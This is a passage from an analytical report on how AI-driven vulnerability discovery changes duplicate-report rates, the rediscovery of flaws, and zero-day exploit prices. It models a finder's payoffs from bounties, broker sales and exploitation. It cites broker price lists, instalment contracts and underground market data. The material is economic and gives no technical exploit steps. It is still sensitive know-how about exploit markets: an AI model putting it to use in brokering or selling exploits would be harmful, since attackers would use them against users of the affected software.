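ROI AI (2026), a firm that reports flaws, disagreed. It had sent a dozen or so reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If a third of flaws drew exactly two reports each, one report in four would arrive second, and twelve reports would all arrive first only about 3% of the time. This is evidence against applying Samba's estimate to that project. The evidence is weaker if the maintainers had not yet worked through the reports, which is quite possible because many maintainers had long backlogs that year.

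A third is high, but not far outside the range from before AI. Android's share was 21.9% in 2015 and 2016. The bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues a duplicate rate of 16.9% for its most severe flaws and 28.1% for the next level down. Quick duplicates also happened before AI. In Chrome, the largest group of second reports came within a week of the first. The developers' messages on the mailing list are good evidence that duplicates are common and fast in some important projects, but they don't show how much the rate has risen, because none of the developers gave an earlier figure for the same project.

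When the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models have found, only 2 of 2,736 entries were marked as duplicates. A rate close to Samba's would have produced hundreds. Perhaps few others were looking for flaws in many of the places Anthropic searched. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, many of which presumably attract less attention than Linux. But the ledger may also be missing duplicates, because maintainers can't identify one in a report they haven't read. Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, so its published accuracy rate doesn't show how many there are.

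Finders have trouble counting duplicates because some reports are private. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents that search for flaws, explains that a maintainer may already have a private report of a finding that appears in no public record. Unless the maintainer mentions that report, the finder will go on believing that she was first.

Duplicates also turn up among people who have built working exploits, not only in low-effort, half-checked reports. At Pwn2Own, a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, contestants attack up-to-date products in front of judges, who call it a collision if a contestant's flaw is already known. At the Berlin contest in May 2026, the Zero Day Initiative (2026) paid $1,298,250 for 47 unique zero-days. One contestant broke into Red Hat Linux with two flaws, one of which was already known. Another entry, against the AI tool Ollama, used a flaw from an earlier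 attempt at the same contest. Two teams exploited Anthropic's Claude Code, and according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026), both used flaws that the organizers already had on file. These cases don't give a collision rate, which would require a full count of collisions and entries.

### Duplicates and attackers

Someone keeping a flaw secret, or a vendor deciding how fast to fix it, most wants to know whether an attacker has it. Duplicate reports are only indirect evidence. If two strangers with ordinary tools find the same flaw in one week, a criminal with the same tools could have found it too. But attackers don't file reports, so a flaw with only one report may already be in a criminal's hands, and even five reports don't prove that any attacker has it. The 2017 studies have the same gap, since RAND detected a second discovery only when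 it became public, and Herr and colleagues only when somebody reported it.

Many people who now send duplicates could not build an exploit chain from the flaws they found. An attacker trying to break into phones also has no reason to search most of the software that volunteers search.

Records of attacks provide a partial check on how often a second party finds the same flaw. VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that AI had helped to find in the first half of 2026. CyberScoop reported that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, in line with the rate for all flaws. Some of those attacks may have begun after publication, when anyone could read about the flaw.

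The US government's catalog of exploited flaws provides a more useful measure. Among flaws that entered the catalog within 90 days of publication, Lbath and colleagues found that 24% to 30% entered it on or before the day of publication, with no trend since 2022. That share should have risen if attackers were finding many more flaws during the embargo and using them at once. The 2026 data cover only flaws published up to mid-July. The catalog also includes only attacks that somebody noticed, so undetected use by an intelligence agency would not appear.

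### Why AI searches find the same flaws, and when they don't

When people search for a flaw independently, the rates at which they find it add up. Ten searchers who each find it at a rate of 0.006 a year have a combined rate of 0.06, which matches RAND's yearly figure. With 26 searchers, each twice as fast, the combined rate is 0.31, and the chance that somebody finds the flaw within a year rises from about 6% to 27%.

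The doubling of skill is an assumption, but the increase in searchers is close to what public records show. According to Lbath and colleagues, the CVE entries that name a finder credited 2.6 times as many different finders in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Previously uncredited finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. AI seems to have brought in people who could not have done this work without it.

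This arithmetic assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, so it understates the risk. A flaw that one searcher has found is more likely to be an easy one, which others can find too. Suppose that half the flaws in a program are shallow, so that any searcher has a 90% chance of finding each one, and half are deep, with a 10% chance. A searcher will find half of all the flaws on average, and nine in ten of those will be shallow. A second searcher will therefore find 82% of the flaws on the first one's list, rather than the 50% that equal difficulty would imply.

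Shared models could make duplicate finds much more common, because people who use the same model share its strengths and blind spots. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested how similar different models' finds are. They work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws. They gave ten inexpensive models the unpatched code for 95 published flaws that AISLE's system had discovered in eight projects, including OpenSSL and curl. Each model made four attempts at each flaw. A finding counted only if it identified the same code, cause, attack and effect as the published flaw.

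In the version of the test where the models first wrote themselves a short briefing on the code, all ten models found 21 of the 95 flaws and all ten missed 11. Each model found between 38 and 65. If each model's successes had fallen at random among the flaws, the expected number found by all ten would have been about 0.2, and the expected number missed by all ten about 0.03, so the results overlapped far more than chance would produce. The programming language explains much of the overlap. Eighteen of the 21 flaws that every model found were in JavaScript or PHP, which are common in web applications, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in C, which is used for much of the internet's basic infrastructure.

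This is bad news for anyone holding a secret flaw in a web application. The cheapest model cost three cents per million tokens read. But the test was easier than a real search because the models were told which files to examine. It also used only flaws that an AI system had already found, which leaves out those that only a human or a different kind of tool would notice.

The same experiment contains the best evidence that AI searches do not always find the same flaws. On average, a single attempt found only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four attempts, so two people who give one model the same question can easily get different answers. Mixing models helped more than repeating the best one. Twelve attempts across three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts with the best single model found 65 for $128. The ten models together found 84.

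Some flaws also take longer to rediscover because models differ in what they can find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether more widely available models could rediscover six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos, which was then open only to selected partners. GPT-5.5 found three of the six in 18 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 found one.

How a search is organized also affects how often two parties find the same flaw. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects. Agents that coordinated through a shared forum and agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found surprisingly few of the same flaws. A finder with an unusual method can therefore still expect others to miss some of the flaws they find, but someone who searches a popular program with a popular model and an obvious prompt should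 not.

Even an unusual finder's advantage may not last, because open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only about eight months. If others find the flaw at a rate of 0.06 per year while only she has a model good enough to find it, and the rate rises to 0.9 when an equally good model becomes available to everyone eight months later, the chance that somebody else finds it within the year is 29%, with most of that risk in the last four months. A flaw that has stayed secret for ten years is no safer than a new one against a kind of search that did not exist until this year.

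Old flaws are becoming public much faster. Lbath and colleagues counted reports of severe flaws that had been in the code for at least a decade, wherever they could establish the code's age. Between July and October 2026, the monthly number was 6 to 11 times its 2025 level. If flaws in private collections behave like these, and the number remaining in old code has not changed much, RAND's rate of 0.06 would now be between 0.36 and 0.65, and others would find 30% to 48% of a collection each year. This rough estimate does not depend on anyone's memory of how many duplicates used to arrive, but it is probably high for a group like BUSBY, which may look where others don't. The age of the code is known for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2% to 3% of the rest.

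### Sparse or dense

The number of flaws in a program affects how long the surge of discoveries can last and how much good each fix does. Suppose a program contains *N* undiscovered flaws, all equally easy to find, and outsiders find *F* of them a year. Each flaw then has a yearly rediscovery rate of about *F*/*N*. If there are 100 flaws and outsiders find 20 a year, a given flaw has an 18% chance of being found within the year. If there are 6,000, the figure HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* uses for the dense case, the chance is 0.3%.

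The debate over how plentiful flaws are began before AI was used to find them. Ablon and Bogart recount that in 2014 Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, while the security expert Dan Geer thought them sparse enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them up. If Geer was right, fixing a flaw often removes one an attacker would have found, duplicates should be common, and new discoveries should dwindle as vendors work through the supply. If flaws are dense, an attacker who loses one can find another, duplicates should be rare, and discoveries should continue for as long as people pay for the search. RAND's low yearly figure fits a dense supply, but Ablon and Bogart point out that it would also fit if flaws were very hard to find.

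Earlier studies cited by Lbath and colleagues found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software in general, but did find a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Then in 2026 Mythos Preview produced several dozen new findings in OpenBSD. The audits had apparently found what human auditors could find at the time but missed many other flaws. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, similarly argues that flaws seemed sparse across the industry because people could only find them slowly.

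Vulnerabilities appear to be dense in 2026 so far, meaning that finding some doesn't noticeably deplete the supply. CVE entries were still rising in October, and Lbath and colleagues found no sign that flaws were running out in the code they could date. In Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents, the coordinating group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate.

Fixing one flaw also seems to leave similar ones in the same package. *X.js* (2026), a study of packages for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, counted how often a new advisory concerned the same type of flaw in the same package as an earlier one, even though the earlier fix worked. Through 2024, these repeats never made up more than 10% of a year's advisories. In 2026 they made up 45%, or 125 of 278. In AI agents and tools, the next such flaw typically followed within 11 days. The increase may instead be due to developers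 who write code with AI adding new flaws as fast as others remove old ones. In that case the supply of flaws would not run out, even if it was small to begin with.

Samba's duplicates are compatible with a dense supply of flaws. A dense supply should make duplicates rare, but people who use the same model may find the same flaws. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. By the same method, if two teams each find 50 flaws and 10 are the same, the estimate is 50 × 50 / 10, or 250 flaws. If both teams use the same model and it leads them to the same shallow flaws, 30 might match, and the estimate would fall to 83 although the software has not changed. Frequent duplicates may only mean that there are few flaws this year's popular models can easily find, compared with the number of people looking.

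If that is right, duplicates should rise sharply after each important model release and decline as vendors fix what the new model can find, while the deepest flaws stay private throughout. Vendors could check this by running the same model, with the same budget, on their code before and after a round of fixes. A steep fall in new findings would mean that the fixes had removed most of the flaws that model could find, though a stronger model might still find many more.

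## What exploit buyers pay for, and how prices respond

As more people become able to find a flaw, buyers should expect to lose the use of it sooner. How much this lowers the price depends on what they want the flaw for and what alternatives they have.

Pesoli and colleagues treat price as the result of five things: the flaw's usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity and fitness for an operation, the legal risk, and the available substitutes. The cost of finding the flaw matters only indirectly, because it affects how many sellers can offer something similar. Cheap substitutes can keep the price low. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) cites a US indictment alleging that i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into. At those prices, a buyer who only wants to read a few people's email has little reason to spend millions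 on an exploit chain.

### Exclusive, reliable and lasting access

A criminal case revealed one broker's terms for buying exploits. Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, which develops exploits for the US government and its allies, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes the contracts, which ran from 2022 to 2025. The broker generally promised a first payment once it had confirmed that the code worked, and more if the code kept working. In one deal, Williams agreed to provide at least three months of support for $10,000 a month. In another, the broker promised him $300,000 at once and two later payments of $100,000. Buyers value support because a routine update can break an exploit even when the vendor doesn't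 know the flaw exists.

Trenchant still had the same tools, so Operation Zero did not get exclusivity, though it may not have known who its supplier was. Williams didn't get exclusivity either. He later discovered a South Korean broker using code he had written and sold, which suggests that Operation Zero was reselling it.

Older deals also tied payment to time. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents compiled from court records, leaks and press reports, lists purchases by Hacking Team, an Italian spyware firm whose internal files leaked in 2015. In 2013 the firm agreed to pay $45,000 for an Adobe Flash exploit that the seller could also sell to others, with half due at once and the rest in two monthly instalments. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an exclusive Adobe Reader exploit, but the two products differ in too many ways for the gap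 to measure the value of exclusivity. A 2024 advert on a criminal forum gives a cleaner comparison because it offered the same attack on a Fortinet network device at two prices, about $30,000 without exclusivity and about $60,000 with it.

Magnet Forensics, a Canadian firm that sells phone-hacking tools to police forces, had kept a flaw in two generations of iPhone chips secret. In a July 2026 lawsuit, it accuses a former contractor of passing his work on the flaw to a Spanish company, Paradigm Shift, which then published research about it. According to Antipov (2026), in *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть*, Magnet complains that the publication drew Apple's attention and that the risk of a fix sharply reduces the tool's value to its customers. Magnet has an obvious reason to stress its losses in court, but its complaint fits the terms Williams signed, in which much of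 the money depended on how long the access would last.

### What brokers offer

Brokers rarely reveal what they pay for exploits, but a few publish the prices they offer. The most detailed list still in circulation is a 2024 list from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that sells to institutional customers. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the list. The table gives a selection.

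| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain, victim need not click | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, full chain, victim need not click | $5 million |
| Chrome on a phone, full chain, one click | $2 million to $3 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million |
| WordPress, running the attacker's code | $500,000 |
| Firefox on a desktop computer, full chain | $300,000 |
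| Windows or Linux, raising an ordinary user's privileges | $100,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet network device | $100,000 |
| Home router | $50,000 |

In an announcement quoted by Security Affairs, Crowdfense offered $10,000 to $9 million for full chains or exclusive, previously unreported capabilities. It would pay a proportional share for partial chains.

These offers are far higher than what exploits now cost to produce. XBOW's Chrome chain cost roughly $50,000 including wages, while the offer was $1.5 million. Searchlight Cyber's successful run against WordPress cost about $25, while the offer was $500,000. If brokers paid these sums to any seller, finders would rush to sell until the price fell. Brokers may have cut their prices without updating the list. Or they may reject most of what people send them, because the exploits aren't reliable or hard enough to detect, or because they don't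 trust the seller.

TrendAI, which owns the Zero Day Initiative, concludes that exploits for firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network are underpriced for the access they give. State-sponsored spies like these devices because one exploit can open hundreds of organisations, yet Crowdfense offers at most $100,000 for such exploits, which puts them near the bottom of the table. TrendAI compares Crowdfense's prices with prizes at Pwn2Own. Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the prize for a phone exploit but only 2 to 5 times the prize for a home router exploit. TrendAI buys flaws itself, in competition with brokers, so it has an interest in how sellers see these prices.

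Competition among sellers seems a more likely explanation. When several sellers can supply access to the same firewall, a buyer only has to pay slightly more than the lowest price any of them would accept, however valuable the access is. If AI made iPhone exploit chains as plentiful as firewall exploits, competition would lower their price too, even if governments still wanted to read suspects' phones just as much.

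### Why the lists are weak evidence

Offers for phone exploits rose for a decade. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* puts Crowdfense's top price in 2019 at $3 million. Crowdfense's iPhone offer in 2024 was $7 million, an increase of about 18% a year. Zerodium, an American broker that published the first full price chart, raised its top iPhone offer from $500,000 in late 2015 (excluding a temporary $1 million promotion) to $2 million in 2019. But it also cut its offer for iPhone attacks that need a click from $1.5 million to $1 million, citing oversupply, according to Ellis. The price of one kind of iPhone exploit could therefore fall while brokers offered more for another, long before AI found many flaws.

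Later offers were higher. Operation Zero advertised up to $20 million for phone exploit chains in 2023, and in March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for a full chain against the messaging app Telegram. In August 2025 a company less than a month old offered $20 million for a way to hack any smartphone by text message, according to Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025). In February 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero and a UAE broker called Advance Security Solutions, apparently the same company that made the August 2025 offer.

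A company can publish prices for exploits without buying any. Krebs on Security (2026) traced IRIS C2, a company near Washington that advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million, to two men who had pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud and had earlier set up fake intelligence companies. Its advertised range looks much like Crowdfense's. A reader who treated published offers as market data would have counted it as further evidence that prices were holding up in 2026.

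Public lists can also understate what buyers pay. SecurityWeek reported that when Operation Zero made its $20 million offer, its chief executive said Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their lists, which they hadn't updated. Zerodium's list has since disappeared, and the company appears to have closed in early 2025. When TrendAI surveyed the market in early 2026, it still had to use Crowdfense's prices from 2024. If the cost of finding flaws collapses and a list stays the same, actual prices may still have changed.

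### What sellers received

Confirmed sales are rarer and smaller than advertised offers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, says Williams's contracts were worth up to $4 million and that he received $1.3 million. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* divides the $1.3 million by the eight components to get about $162,000 each. It compares this with Operation Zero's $20 million offer and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one.

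That comparison exaggerates the gap between advertised and actual prices. The $20 million was for a complete chain that takes over a phone, while Williams sold components. He also had not received everything he was owed when the FBI confronted him. By the value of the contracts, the average is about $500,000. One contract, signed in December 2023 for $2 million, was consistent with an offer that Operation Zero had advertised that September, according to the court document. So a broker signed at least one contract at its advertised price, though nobody outside the case knows how much of the $2 million it paid.

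Other sales suggest a more ordinary gap between asking and selling prices. The seller of the exclusive Adobe Reader exploit listed it at $100,000 and accepted $80,500, and Hacking Team bargained another seller down from $150,000 to $95,000 for a Windows exploit. Intermediaries also take a share, and Ellis cites two former brokers whose commissions were around 15% to 17%.

These deals are all too old to show how cheap AI discovery has affected prices. Williams signed his last known contract in June 2025, nearly a year before Mythos Preview.

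### Underground markets

Criminals pay much less than governments and mostly want different things. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) infiltrated a prominent Russian cybercrime market, collected data on the exploits traded there from 2010 to 2017, and compared them with attack records from the security company Symantec. The market served people who infect computers in bulk, so most of the exploits it sold were not zero-days. Prices rose over the period even though the number of traders and exploits grew, which can happen when demand grows faster than supply.

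Allodi also found that attackers were less likely to use an expensive exploit on a large scale. If cheaper discovery reduces the price of common exploits, more attackers may use each one. Some sellers also rent out exploits as a service, which greatly reduces the cost of an attack.

The most recent survey, by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE, covers adverts for zero-day exploits on underground sites from January to October 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports that Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers, WordPress for 15%, Fortinet and Linux for 7% each, Google's services for 5% and macOS for 2%. About a third of the exploits let an attacker run code remotely, and another 27% gave more privileges to an attacker who already had access to the system. Phones are not among the main product groups, so sellers of seven-figure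 iPhone exploit chains evidently don't advertise them on these sites.

Some of the deals closed in less than six hours. Buyers may have hurried because they expected the flaws to become useless soon, or good offers may always have sold this fast. BI.ZONE has no earlier figure for comparison. Nearly all the WordPress offers were for flaws in third-party plugins, not WordPress itself. One seller offered five flaws in a single plugin as a package, and another offered seven across several plugins, which suggests that a single plugin flaw is not worth much. BI.ZONE, which sells information about threats, had no independent confirmation that the exploits did what the sellers claimed, and only a quarter of the adverts were for exploits said to work on current versions.

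Asking prices also occasionally become public. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) recorded an $80,000 asking price for a zero-day in Joomla, a program for running websites. Zerodium had offered up to $100,000 for the same kind of exploit in 2019. One asking price can't establish a trend, but this seller didn't think AI had made a Joomla exploit nearly worthless.

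### What a shorter life does to the price

Suppose an exploit gives its buyer access worth *u* dollars a year for as long as it works. If the risk of losing it is the same every week, the chance that it still works after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*L*), where *L* is its life expectancy. The buyer also values money later less than money now, at a discount rate *r*. Adding up everything the buyer can expect to gain gives

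value = ∫₀^∞ *u* e^(−*rt*) e^(−*t*/*L*) d*t* = *u* / (*r* + 1/*L*)

The risk of losing the exploit adds to the discount rate. With RAND's life expectancy of 6.9 years, that risk, 1/*L*, is 14.5% a year, and adding a discount rate of 10% gives 24.5%. Dividing *u* by 0.245 gives 4.1*u*. The table repeats the calculation for shorter lives.

| Life expectancy | Value to the buyer | Yearly use that would justify $5 million | Most a buyer would pay if a year's use is worth $1.2 million |
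|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 4.1*u* | $1.2 million | about $5 million |
| 1 year | 0.9*u* | $5.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 3 months | 0.24*u* | $20.5 million | $300,000 |

Few agencies could justify the $20.5 million. In 2013 the US National Security Agency budgeted a total of $25.1 million for secret purchases of software flaws, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. A spyware company could justify the price more easily because it can use one chain for many customers. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, charged a new customer $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for ten phones, according to a 2016 price list. Eighteen such customers would bring in $20.7 million. But each extra customer also makes it more likely that somebody will notice an attack and report the flaw, so raising *u* this way shortens *L*.

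Even the $300,000 in the last row is several times what XBOW's Chrome chain cost to build. Shorter exploit lifetimes could therefore remove most of the price without driving sellers out of the market, if buyers would accept a chain of that quality.

The figures are only an illustration. The formula treats access as equally valuable every day, which isn't true for some buyers. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 to get into a single iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. It needed to get in only once, so an exploit that lasted a week would have done as well as one that lasted seven years. The formula also gives the most a buyer should be willing to pay, and competition between sellers can push the actual price far below that. Finally, the formula assumes that the risk of losing an exploit is constant, which is probably no longer true if rediscovery surges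 after each important model release.

A fix to any one flaw in a chain can also break the whole chain. Ellis cites a 2019 talk by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, who showed that taking lasting control of an iPhone required about five components in 2015 and about ten by 2019. If others find each of a chain's *k* flaws independently at a yearly rate λ, the chain lasts 1/(*k*λ) years on average. At RAND's yearly rate of 0.06, a chain of five flaws would last an average of 3.3 years and a chain of ten 1.7 years. If λ has risen to 0.36, the lower estimate from this year's reports of old flaws, a chain of ten would last just over three months.

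In practice, an exploit chain should last longer, since some of its parts are techniques that don't depend on a particular flaw, and the seller can replace parts that break. But replacing them is expensive. Ellis estimates that on the best-defended targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months. So the hardening that makes new chains scarce also makes existing ones more likely to break. AI could make replacement parts cheaper. Buyers might then pay suppliers for a year of working access and let them substitute new flaws as the old ones stop working.

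### Will prices fall, rise or split?

Prices could fall if exploits stay usable for less time and more people sell them. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) uses the term "half-day" for a flaw that is technically a zero-day but is in software that AI models search so heavily that a buyer must assume somebody else will soon find it. A half-day is worth as much as any other zero-day for a short time, and then it may be worth nothing.

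d'Antoine adds that the search itself can spoil exclusivity. A researcher who finds a flaw with another company's model can't be certain that the company, or whoever has access to its systems, won't learn of it. Buyers might then pay more for a flaw from a model that the finder runs on her own machines. Some buyers may also come to believe that they can make all the exploits they need, and stop shopping.

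D'Antoine, who runs the offensive research firm Margin Research, expects the market to swing between too many half-days and too few, rather than a steady decline. The swings would depend on the target and the models available at the time. She also admits that the surge in published flaws is an imperfect guide to the number of exploits an attacker can use. She advises buyers to form closer partnerships with the industry instead of ordering single exploits from a few suppliers. That advice would suit her firm, but it also follows from the formula. If each exploit lasts three months, a buyer who needs access all year has to buy about four.

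In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that the top prices for exploits will keep rising. He accepts that flaws anyone can find with a simple prompt to a public model are now worth almost nothing. But vendors fix the easy flaws and harden their products, so the remaining flaws are harder to find and fewer people know about them. Each new model makes more flaws easy to find, and buyers compete for those that are still hard to find. His main evidence is that brokers' top offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and are between $7 million and $9 million today.

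The word "today" weakens Vlcek's argument, because the $7 million and $9 million offers date from 2024, two years before the models that made discovery cheap. The offers show that prices can keep rising while older automated tools improve, which supports Vlcek's argument, but they can't show how prices react to tools that didn't yet exist. Rising offers also don't prove that flaws became scarcer, since governments may have wanted phone exploits more.

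Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells an AI system that it says finds flaws other tools miss, so it profits if customers believe that such flaws are becoming more valuable. Its test of ten inexpensive models gives his claim some support, because 11 of the 95 flaws were missed by all ten. The test doesn't show how long cheap models will keep missing such flaws. If the next generation finds them within eight months, a buyer will pay for only eight months of exclusivity, and under the formula the flaws are worth only 0.6*u*.

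Pesoli and colleagues expect the market to split by type of product. Unchecked candidate reports would get cheaper, while defenders would pay a premium for validated findings that come with a working test and a proposed fix. Exploit chains good enough for an intelligence agency would remain a separate, expensive product, because AI has helped least with the stealth and reliability their buyers want. Both Bynario and Vanta, the security-compliance company where the third author works, could gain if defenders spent more.

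Ellis, who founded the bounty company Bugcrowd, also foresees a split, but within the offensive market. He expects a few governments to buy very expensive exploit chains and many police forces to buy cheap tools that unlock a phone at the press of a button, while the trade in between dwindles because nobody there can afford the maintenance. Zerodium cut its price for one-click iPhone attacks while other brokers were raising their best offers, which fits this pattern.

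### Prices that would decide between them

All of these writers expect easily found flaws to lose value, so a fall in the price of WordPress plugin exploits would not favor any of them over the others. They disagree about the most expensive exploits. The most useful evidence would be what one broker actually paid each year for an iPhone chain with the same requirements and the same promise of exclusivity. A fall after 2025 would count against Vlcek and both versions of the split. A rise would suggest that fewer people can supply such chains, or that buyers want them more, and that either change outweighs the value the chains lose by working for less time.

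Headline prices alone don't show how much sellers receive, because contract terms can hide a fall. If the monthly instalments for Hacking Team's $45,000 Flash exploit stopped as soon as Adobe fixed the flaw, the seller could expect about $44,600 if the exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years, but about $36,300 if it had one of three months. A broker could keep its list prices unchanged and still pay about a fifth less, and could save more by moving a larger share of the price into later instalments. Conversely, if an exploit chain sells for more in 2027 but the price includes a year of replacement parts, the extra money may be for maintenance alone.

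The premium for exclusivity would be harder to disguise. The Fortinet seller asked twice as much for an exclusive sale. If buyers come to think that someone else will find the flaw within weeks whatever the seller promises, the ratio of exclusive to non-exclusive prices should fall towards one. The ratio should rise for difficult targets if Vlcek is right that real exclusivity is getting scarcer and more valuable, because buyers would pay much more for sole access. Forum sellers sometimes publish both prices, so BI.ZONE or a similar firm could track the ratio for common targets without seeing any completed deals.

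Outsiders will probably have to wait for another leak or trial to learn the prices of the most expensive exploits. Williams signed his first contract in April 2022 and pleaded guilty in October 2025. With a similar delay, a contract signed the month Mythos Preview appeared would become public in late 2029.

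## Selling, disclosing or exploiting: how the finder's choice shifts

A finder who has just built a working exploit can't wait for a court case to tell her what brokers pay. She has to choose on rough estimates of what each option is worth. If she reports the flaw to a vendor with a bounty program, her payoff is

disclosing = bounty × chance of acceptance × chance of being first + reputation

With a 90% chance of acceptance and an 80% chance of being first, a $250,000 bounty is worth an expected $180,000 to the finder, plus whatever the credit does for her career, minus the value of the time she spends answering the vendor's questions. That time hardly mattered when the search took months, but it matters more when the search takes an afternoon.

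Brokers often pay in stages and stop if the flaw dies, so her payoff from a sale is

selling = sum of (each instalment × chance that the flaw still works when it falls due)

The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018) reports that brokers typically pay half up front, a quarter after 30 days if nobody has discovered the flaw, and the last quarter after another 30 days. Leaked Hacking Team emails contain similar terms. *Hacking Team* (Tsyrklevich, 2015) describes a broker's contract that split any price above $40,000 in the same proportions and reduced the payments if a patch came first. In another negotiation, the buyer was to pay half at once and the rest in four monthly instalments. Some sellers instead replace an exploit that stops working. In April 2015 Hacking Team agreed to pay the freelance developer Vitaliy Toropov $39,000 for a Flash exploit. A patch disabled it within a month,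 and Toropov sent another one free.

If she uses the flaw herself, her payoff is

exploiting = gain − (chance of being caught × penalty)

How long a flaw stays usable matters less to someone exploiting it if the gain comes quickly. A thief who finds a flaw in a smart contract may be able to drain the contract in minutes, while a ransomware gang has to break into each victim's network and then negotiate.

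### Scruples and risks

Many finders would not choose the largest of these sums. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, quote interviews with researchers who had faced the choice. One was more likely to report flaws now that the mortgage was no longer a worry, but would have taken "every dollar I could get" ten or fifteen years earlier. Another turned down a mysterious buyer's offer of "life-changing money" after weighing the ethics. Park and Park suggest treating these scruples as a cost that each finder subtracts from the profit of selling or exploiting. The first researcher's answer implies that this cost can change over a person's life.

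Selling has practical drawbacks too. In *Selling 0-days to governments and offensive security companies*, Shwartz (2019) advises researchers based on his experience as a broker. The buyer tests the exploit, usually for 14 days, before paying anything. If the price is below about $100,000, the buyer then usually pays in full, while larger deals divide the risk between buyer and seller. In some countries the seller needs an export license, which isn't needed to report the same flaw to its vendor. Shwartz closed his firm after it attracted the attention of "a major player" and somebody threatened him in a café.

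### A $250,000 bounty against a $3 million sale

In its 2024 price list, Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for a full exploit chain against Chrome on a phone. Google paid XBOW a $250,000 bounty for a chain against Chrome on a desktop. The targets differ, but the figures are a reasonable starting point for comparing a sale with a bounty.

Suppose the broker pays the $3 million in equal instalments over a year and stops when the flaw dies. If the flaw has a life expectancy of *L* years and the same risk of dying every week, the seller can expect

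$3 million × *L* × (1 − e^(−1/*L*))

The last column of the table shows what she could expect under the quicker terms that The Register describes.

| Life expectancy | Equal instalments over a year | Multiple of the bounty | Half at once, the rest within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | $2.8 million | 11 | $3.0 million |
| 1 year | $1.9 million | 8 | $2.8 million |
| 3 months | $0.74 million | 3 | $2.4 million |

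With a year of instalments, the gap narrows from elevenfold to threefold, and it would close at a life expectancy of about one month. With the quicker terms, it hardly narrows. The longest payment schedule Tsyrklevich describes ran for four months, so a year is harsher on the seller than any of those deals. But brokers who expect flaws to become useless sooner have a reason to ask for longer terms.

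Sellers, by contrast, have reason to want their money early. Shwartz warns that a lower offer may turn out better if the flaw becomes worthless. If a flaw is expected to last one year, $2 million on the day of the sale is worth slightly more than $3 million paid over the following year.

A buyer who pays early bears the risk of losing the flaw, and should offer less for it. At a discount rate of 10%, cutting the flaw's life expectancy from 6.9 years to three months reduces the value of continuous access by 94%. If the buyer would previously have paid at most $3 million, the new limit is about $180,000, which is less than the bounty. Lower offers can therefore close the gap even if paying in instalments doesn't. No public record of recent sales shows whether this has happened.

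The broker may also reject the exploit. If the finder has only a one-in-three chance of completing the sale, the $0.74 million is worth about $245,000 to her, roughly the same as a certain bounty. Even then, if she cared only about money and the bounty's rules allowed it, she would do better to try the broker first and report the flaw if the broker rejects it. That plan is worth about $350,000, after allowing for a 14% risk that the flaw loses its value during two weeks of testing.

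The narrower gap matters most to finders with moderate scruples. A finder who reports a flaw gives up about $2.5 million if the flaw's life expectancy is 6.9 years, but only about $490,000 if it is three months. A researcher who would sell for an extra $2 million but not for an extra half a million therefore switches from selling to the broker to reporting to the vendor, even though selling still pays three times as much.

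### The race between researchers and attackers

A finder can choose whether to sell, disclose or exploit a flaw only if she finds it before an attacker does. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models that race. The vendor first decides when to release its software and announces one bounty for severe flaws and another for minor ones. Researchers and attackers see these decisions, then simultaneously choose how hard to search. Expert researchers can find severe flaws, while non-experts look only for minor ones. Attackers look only for severe flaws because minor ones earn them almost nothing. Only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything from it.

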